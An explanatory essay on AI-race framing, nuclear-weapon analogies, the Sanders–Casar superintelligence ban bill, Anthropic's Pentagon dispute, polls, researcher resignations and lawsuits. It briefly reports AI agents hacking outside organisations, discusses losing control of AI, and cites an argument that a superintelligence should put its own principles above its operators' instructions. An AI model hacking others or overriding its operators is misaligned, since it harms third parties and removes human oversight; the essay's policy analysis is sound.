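In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, also argued against an American Manhattan Project for AI. A huge desert complex would be easy for satellites to find, and they expected rivals to intervene before someone else could gain permanent control or lose control of the AI. Rivals would start with spying, they thought, then turn to covert sabotage of training runs and open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort.

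"Superintelligence Strategy" favors continued competition by the United States and relies on the threat of sabotage to deter bids for dominance, an arrangement it calls "mutual assured AI malfunction". It also recommends that governments keep chips and model weights away from terrorists and build up their own chip industries. Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, treat the likelihood of attack as a reason to negotiate.

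Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that anyone would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a rival's project, and both the United States and China would be reluctant to bomb a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government that could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk. Nobody can count AI capability as spies once counted missiles, so both sides might also enter a crisis believing they were ahead.

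These doubts both help and hurt the case for a national project. If rivals would not attack, a race is less likely to cause a war. But then the threat of sabotage would not restrain anyone either, and the danger of losing control would remain.

### Is China in the race?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race for strategic advantage could do harm even if no race existed. It could frighten other governments and push aside discussion of how to develop AI responsibly. They also saw dangers in an actual race and in the power its winner would have. The Cold War offers an example of what talk of a race can do. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was in fact ahead, but it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

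In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the supposed race to superintelligence was largely an American story. He found little sign that China's government was seeking dominance through AGI, and more interest in using AI to raise productivity and improve services. China's "AI Plus" plan, published that August, fits this account, with targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI by 2027 and 2030. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they wanted the United States to avoid provoking it.

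The evidence about Chinese companies is different. DeepSeek aims to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive said his company was working towards superintelligence. Government aims can also change quickly. In 1940 the United States was spending so little on uranium research that anyone judging by the money would have concluded it did not want a bomb. Ó hÉigeartaigh's account is therefore a good reason not to start a crash programme on the assumption that China already has one, but it doesn't rule out China starting one later.

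Trump has continued to describe a race. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, he said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" when he signed the accord with the AI companies in September 2026, and said there would probably be no second place.

### The case for going ahead

Supporters of a national project can answer that companies are already racing. If so, the alternative to a government project is several badly guarded private ones, whose models China could steal even without an official race. Aschenbrenner also argues that a merged effort could slow down at a dangerous moment because it would have no American competitors close behind. He doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up when the situation changes every week.

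He responds to concerns about the concentration of power by arguing that private control would be worse. He does not want to copy the wartime secrecy, under which even the vice president did not know about the bomb, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. Confirmation would help, but senators would still have to find out what those officials were doing, and the extreme secrecy he wants would make that hard.

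The idea also has support on the left, for different reasons. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that a weapon of mass destruction should not be in the hands of oligarchs. Public ownership for this reason does not require a race and could even be a way to stop one. But once a government owns the labs, its generals and contractors may have their own reasons to continue. Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, which did what they could to keep Washington alarmed.

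Aschenbrenner proposes an offer to China and other countries outside his alliance of democracies, similar to one the United States has made before. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own projects and accept safety rules.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 a committee that included Oppenheimer proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. The committee thought inspection alone would not be enough, because a country with its own plants could switch to making weapons whenever it chose. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. He added punishment for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment. Under the plan, the United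 States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with all atomic weapons destroyed first and controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. Ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic commission approved the plan at the end of December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

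Mistrust explains much of the failure. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union, a closed country, to admit inspectors and stop its own research while the United States still had the only bombs. Stalin had already ordered a full bomb programme in August 1945, so he might have rejected any terms that left him without a bomb. American leaders did not want to disarm before they could check what the Soviets were doing.

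Aschenbrenner's offer has the same weakness, because other countries would have to give up their projects while the United States kept superintelligence and promised not to misuse it. A deal made now would start from a more equal position, since the best Chinese models are months behind the American ones. The United States would have a smaller lead to give up, though it would also have less to bargain with.

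### An atomic agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, when three countries already had the bomb. It promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power but, unlike the authority Baruch proposed, does not own mines or reactors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries accept the agency's inspections and forgo nuclear weapons, while five recognised nuclear powers may keep theirs. A similar agency for AI could make it harder for new developers to reach the frontier, but the precedent gives no reason to expect that it would restrain those already there.

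António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in June 2023 that he favoured such an agency, a month after Altman had asked the Senate for one. The UN's advisory body decided in 2024 that it was too early to create one. In August 2025 the General Assembly instead created a 40-member scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments on AI, neither of which can inspect data centres.

War on the Rocks points out a further difficulty, which is that nuclear states guard every weapon closely, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely as possible. An agency that treated models like warheads would hurt the industry's business, which helps explain why the agency OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have left weaker models alone.

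### The Sanders–Casar bill

Nuclear law also provides a model for a ban. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would prohibit superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. Companies that broke the law would face dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison. In Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors compare the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

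The bill goes further than its model in one respect. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept fissile material and bombs out of private hands but let the government make as many bombs as it wanted. The new bill would bar any person or entity from developing superintelligence. It would also make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop anyone else from developing it, which is at least an attempt to answer the objection that China would carry on.

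The definition in Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI may cause more trouble than the penalties. The sponsors' announcement describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* summarizes the definition as covering any system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that the second wording covers models already on sale. Six days after the bill appeared, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and told officials to draft a legal definition of the new term within 60 days, so Congress may soon have to deal with two very different meanings.

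*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While Congress did little, a contract dispute raised the question of who decides how the military may use AI. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and kill people without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

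On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, days after proposing to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply its technology. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had historically reserved the label for foreign adversaries. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products the same day. Yet the Pentagon kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

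The Pentagon argues that a private supplier should not dictate military operations. The president is elected and the military must obey the law, whereas a chief executive answers to investors. If every supplier could add its own conditions, a commander might discover during a war that a company disapproved of the mission. Anthropic replies that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that threatens people's rights, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*. A company can normally decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the customer can buy from someone else.

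The courts have split. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the designation under one procurement law. She found that the government was free to choose another supplier but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her as saying that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also found that Anthropic had no secret way into models running on national security systems.

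On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but said the test was the company's conduct. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add others that blocked work the military considered necessary. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, though the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

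Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Seventeen former security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons later. They also warned that no company could keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get it blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably hear the case because it had reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

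The nuclear comparison mostly favours the Pentagon. DuPont built and ran the Hanford plutonium works for a fee of one dollar, and had no say in whether the government bombed Nagasaki. If AI is that kind of weapon, it is hard to see why Anthropic should have more say than DuPont did. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a group aligned with Trump used Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI against it in court. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons may help Amodei argue for export controls, but it weakens his claim to set the terms of sale to the Pentagon.

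One part of nuclear practice supports Anthropic, though. War on the Rocks lists the military's refusal of unlawful orders as a check on a president who wants to launch nuclear weapons, and Aschenbrenner relies on the same check when he says that a government can be trusted with superintelligence. When a weapon kills without human involvement, no soldier can refuse the order. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a superintelligence would itself have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Anthropic had built restrictions into Claude that were a much simpler version of this, and the appeals court treated them as grounds for calling the company a security risk.

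Anthropic has lost business over its refusal, but the refusal has not settled what the military may do. Google accepted the term "any lawful purpose" in April, and in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). As long as other companies will sell without Anthropic's two limits, only Congress or the courts can impose them on the Pentagon.

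## How does this language affect what the public thinks of the labs?

Anthropic's opponents in the Pentagon case used warnings the company wrote for the public. Founding missions and comparisons with the atomic bomb can make a lab's work seem important, frighten people, and give critics a standard to hold the lab to. Lawsuits that quote the labs directly are good evidence that critics use them as a standard. It is much harder to tell whether the labs' words have frightened anyone, since people have also been reacting to chatbots, electricity bills and news of hacking.

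### What Americans think of AI

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys based on random samples. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. The table includes three of these surveys, and adds further results for one of them from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The table also includes a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

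| Poll (2026) | Adults asked | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 55% harm, 34% good |
| Pew, June | 3,488 | How does the growing use of AI in daily life make you feel? | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, 37% in between |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | 1,277 | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm? | 73% worry that they have not |
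| Reuters/Ipsos, September | 1,277 | Which matters more, safe development or staying ahead of the world? | 73% safe development, 23% staying ahead |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | 2,545 | How great is the risk of human extinction from AI? | 33% high |

In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent said they were very concerned and 35 per cent said somewhat concerned, for a total of 73 per cent. That is more than twice the share who told Ipsos that the risk of extinction was high. The two results are compatible, because people can reasonably worry about a disaster they think is unlikely.

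People seem to like the companies even less than the technology. *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that 23 per cent of people in closely contested congressional districts had a favourable view of AI companies in July 2026 and 65 per cent had an unfavourable one. In Navigator's national survey in December 2025, 70 per cent were concerned about the increasing use of AI, but 77 per cent used it.

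The labs' warnings do not seem to be the main cause of this mood, since concern has not kept growing with them. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* reports that Pew found 37 per cent of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 52 per cent in 2023. The figure was 52 per cent again in June 2026, after three more years of warnings. Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently, but most of the rise apparently came around the launch of ChatGPT.

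The warnings grew much louder in September 2026, and the polls moved in different directions. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share of respondents who thought AI was harming society rose from 36 to 39 per cent between August and September, which could be chance in a poll with a three-point margin of error. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that favourable opinion of AI rose from 42 to 46 per cent between September and early October, while unfavourable opinion fell from 51 to 45 per cent.

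Most people also worry more about other risks than about extinction. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65 per cent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. When Navigator tested messages about AI in July, the most worrying ones were about children and rising prices.

Executives' popularity gives another rough check on the effect of this language. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, while Zuckerberg says he is surprised that discussion of it is "so filled with doom", according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*. In Navigator's 2025 surveys, 31 per cent of Americans viewed each man favourably and slightly more than half viewed him unfavourably. Neither man's message about AI has made him popular, though the comparison proves little because both have been famous for other reasons for years.

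### Can a metaphor change someone's mind?

Maas cites the best-known test of whether metaphors affect policy views, an experiment in which Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky described crime to one group as a "beast" and to another as a "virus". Both groups saw the same statistics, yet support for policing and punishment was about 18 percentage points higher in the "beast" group. Most participants attributed their views to the statistics, and few thought the metaphor had influenced them.

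Gerard Steen and two colleagues repeated the study in 2014 with four experiments, adding a version without a metaphor, and found that the metaphors had no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had shifted, so the old list of policies no longer measured the same thing. When they updated the list, they found an effect again. An effect that depends this much on which policies are listed is probably small, and one metaphor in a chief executive's interview is unlikely to change many people's views.

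Studies of AI itself suggest that a direct warning has more effect. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave some participants one of three messages about competition between the United States and China. A message about the dangers of an arms race made people less willing to increase investment in military AI. A nationalist message and one about common humanity had little effect. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments with about 10,800 people. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

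None of these experiments used a lab's mission statement or its comparisons with the Manhattan Project. They support the idea that warnings can raise fear, at least right after people read them, but they did not measure whether such language affects people's trust in the lab that uses it.

The wording of a poll can also change how much people seem to care about a race. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose between safety and staying ahead, nearly three-quarters chose safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults surveyed that same month said the United States must develop AI faster than China. Yet they also wanted to slow development, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

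### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not accuse either company of faking it. His reason was that researchers who saw the dangers kept going because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. OpenAI's founders had used much the same belief to justify starting a lab.

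Several colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making models act as their makers intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to Nautilus, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, put the risk of everyone dying at about 50 per cent. These are personal estimates, and the difference between Hubinger's figure and Irving's shows how uncertain they are.

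Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in its first two days. The message had hardly changed, but Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing was better, because by September most Americans had turned against data centres and were ready to hear bad news about the companies building them.

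He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of views indicates that people were paying attention, not that Coxon is right. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Nautilus wrote that AI scientists seemed to be having their "Oppenheimer moment". Like the founders' comparisons, Coxon's post made the labs' work seem historically important, but it did so by accusing the labs.

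### Are the warnings marketing?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting rules written in one's own favour. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports the accusation but thinks Clark and Amodei mean what they say. A simpler version of the charge is that warning of catastrophe is good marketing, because a company that says its product could end the world is also telling customers and investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

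If the warnings are mainly a sales tactic, the following should be true:

- People at the labs are calmer in private than in public.
- People with nothing left to gain from a lab's success stop repeating its warnings.
- Labs support rules that hurt smaller rivals and resist rules that would cost them money.
- Labs go quiet when the warnings become expensive.

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately, as quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. This is one man's account, but Legg's 2011 interview and the OpenAI founders' 2015 emails also contain serious worries about AI, and both date from before either lab had a chatbot to sell.

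Coxon also gave up money to leave Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he resigned after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. His motives were not entirely clean, because he still had shares in OpenAI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when asked about them at Stanford in November, he agreed that they were "blood money" and explained, "I like money, bro". The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that a few days later he promised to give their whole value to AI safety organisations. If warnings really do raise the value of AI companies, his OpenAI shares gave him a reason to issue them, though the promised donation would remove most of that reason.

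Hubinger's and Benton's statements are harder to explain with the theory. Both still worked at Anthropic while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that wanted to reassure investors would be unlikely to have its head of alignment science say that it has no plan. Their statements are good evidence that they are sincere, but weaker evidence about the risk itself, because people who think AI is harmless seldom apply for jobs in alignment.

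The charge fits OpenAI's lobbying better than Anthropic's. While Altman was publicly calling for regulation in 2023, OpenAI was asking European officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed. Anthropic first asked for changes to that bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and in 2025 it endorsed the transparency law that California passed instead. That law does little to keep small competitors out, because its heaviest duties fall on large companies. However, Anthropic already published much of what the law requires, so it had to change little to comply.

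Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, accuses the big AI companies of fighting "tooth and nail against meaningful regulation" and then asking for help with the dangers. The accusation fits some of them but is too sweeping to describe Anthropic's record in California.

Anthropic has also kept warning when it was expensive to do so. By September 2025 its quarrel with the Trump administration had put government contracts worth billions of dollars at risk, according to Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology*, and Amodei sometimes ignored his policy advisers when they suggested toning it down. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in 2026. More than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI, who had no commercial reason to help a competitor, then filed a brief on Anthropic's side, Newswav's *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government* reports.

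Anthropic has also avoided some setbacks. After Coxon's resignation, Altman said it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public in 2026, mainly because of safety concerns, while Anthropic went ahead with its listing. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* notes that OpenAI may have planned to wait anyway. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next". Amodei's essays treat this process as a danger that may need limits. Anthropic therefore presents the same capability to investors as an advantage and to the public as a risk. Both may be true, but this is the best evidence that the warnings and the sales pitch support each other.

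This evidence indicates that some people at the labs believe the warnings, and their employers plausibly profit from that sincerity. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, says that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, and that the company makes building AI look acceptable by presenting safety as a problem it can solve. In his view, the founding mission helps the company's reputation more than the warnings do.

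### The warnings in court

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to bar the companies from developing or releasing any model more capable than their best current one. Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. The nonprofits quote Musk's 2023 statement that AI could cause "civilization destruction" and cite Amodei's warnings, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. They also cite a filing that Anthropic had made two days earlier. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

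The suit relies on California's unfair competition law. The four nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and interfering with other people's computer systems, and point to recent cases in which AI agents hacked outside organisations. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property themselves. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that diverting staff time can count as such a loss, so the argument has some chance of succeeding.

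The executives' warnings help the plaintiffs show that the companies knew about the danger, but not that developing a better model breaks the law. A judge may also be reluctant to stop an entire industry under a statute on business practices. If the suit succeeds, it could have the unwelcome effect of leading company lawyers to advise silence, since an executive who had never mentioned extinction would have given the plaintiffs less to quote. Anthropic can't stay silent altogether, because American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about serious risks.

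OpenAI also faces a lawsuit over its reassurances to the public. Florida sued it in June for allegedly misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then pointed to its pause in training and said it would not resume without more safeguards. Florida's request was still pending in November.

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI because he had sued too late, but several witnesses at the trial described Altman as untruthful. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI* suggests that their testimony may hurt OpenAI's image for longer than the verdict helps it. Some of the witnesses had fallen out with Altman, so their opinions are not neutral. Still, a chief executive's honesty matters mainly to investors and staff at most companies, but Altman's matters to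 the public because in 2015 he proposed himself as one of the five people who would govern the first general AI.

Critics also quote Altman's remark in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Common Dreams sets this beside his reported fortune of more than $3 billion. The remark sounds like a joke, and it would probably have been forgotten if he had not later founded an AI company.

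### Who should make the decisions?

In late November 2026 the leaders of the labs argued over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's head of AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said earlier that month he wanted people to have "the agency over the future", and neither man named Anthropic.

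In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported on 25 November that, according to her sources, some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She also listed earlier remarks by Amodei, who said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and predicted in 2024 that AI systems would lead research and give orders to humans. An old slide that came out in litigation described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

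Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the full post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compares government by AI to autocracy. He writes that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination even if an autocrat would make faster or better decisions. He distinguishes this from letting AI complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is often desirable but sometimes not. He accuses some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

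Amodei's distinction deals with most of the quotations, since a person can let a computer brake their car without giving up their vote. It works less well for his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Amodei offered this economy as one possibility and added that the rewards could derive from human values, but he does not discuss the passage in his reply. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report (*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026).

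Amodei was right that his stated position is close to Altman's. At a conference that month, Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Their companies sell similar products, and both make agents that do longer and longer tasks with less supervision. The two men were mostly arguing about which lab sounds as if it is on people's side.

Altman said it was "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer if they had to lose "all agency and control and voice in the future", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. The October poll for ABC suggests he was right about how the public would react. Sixty-two per cent of Americans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction.
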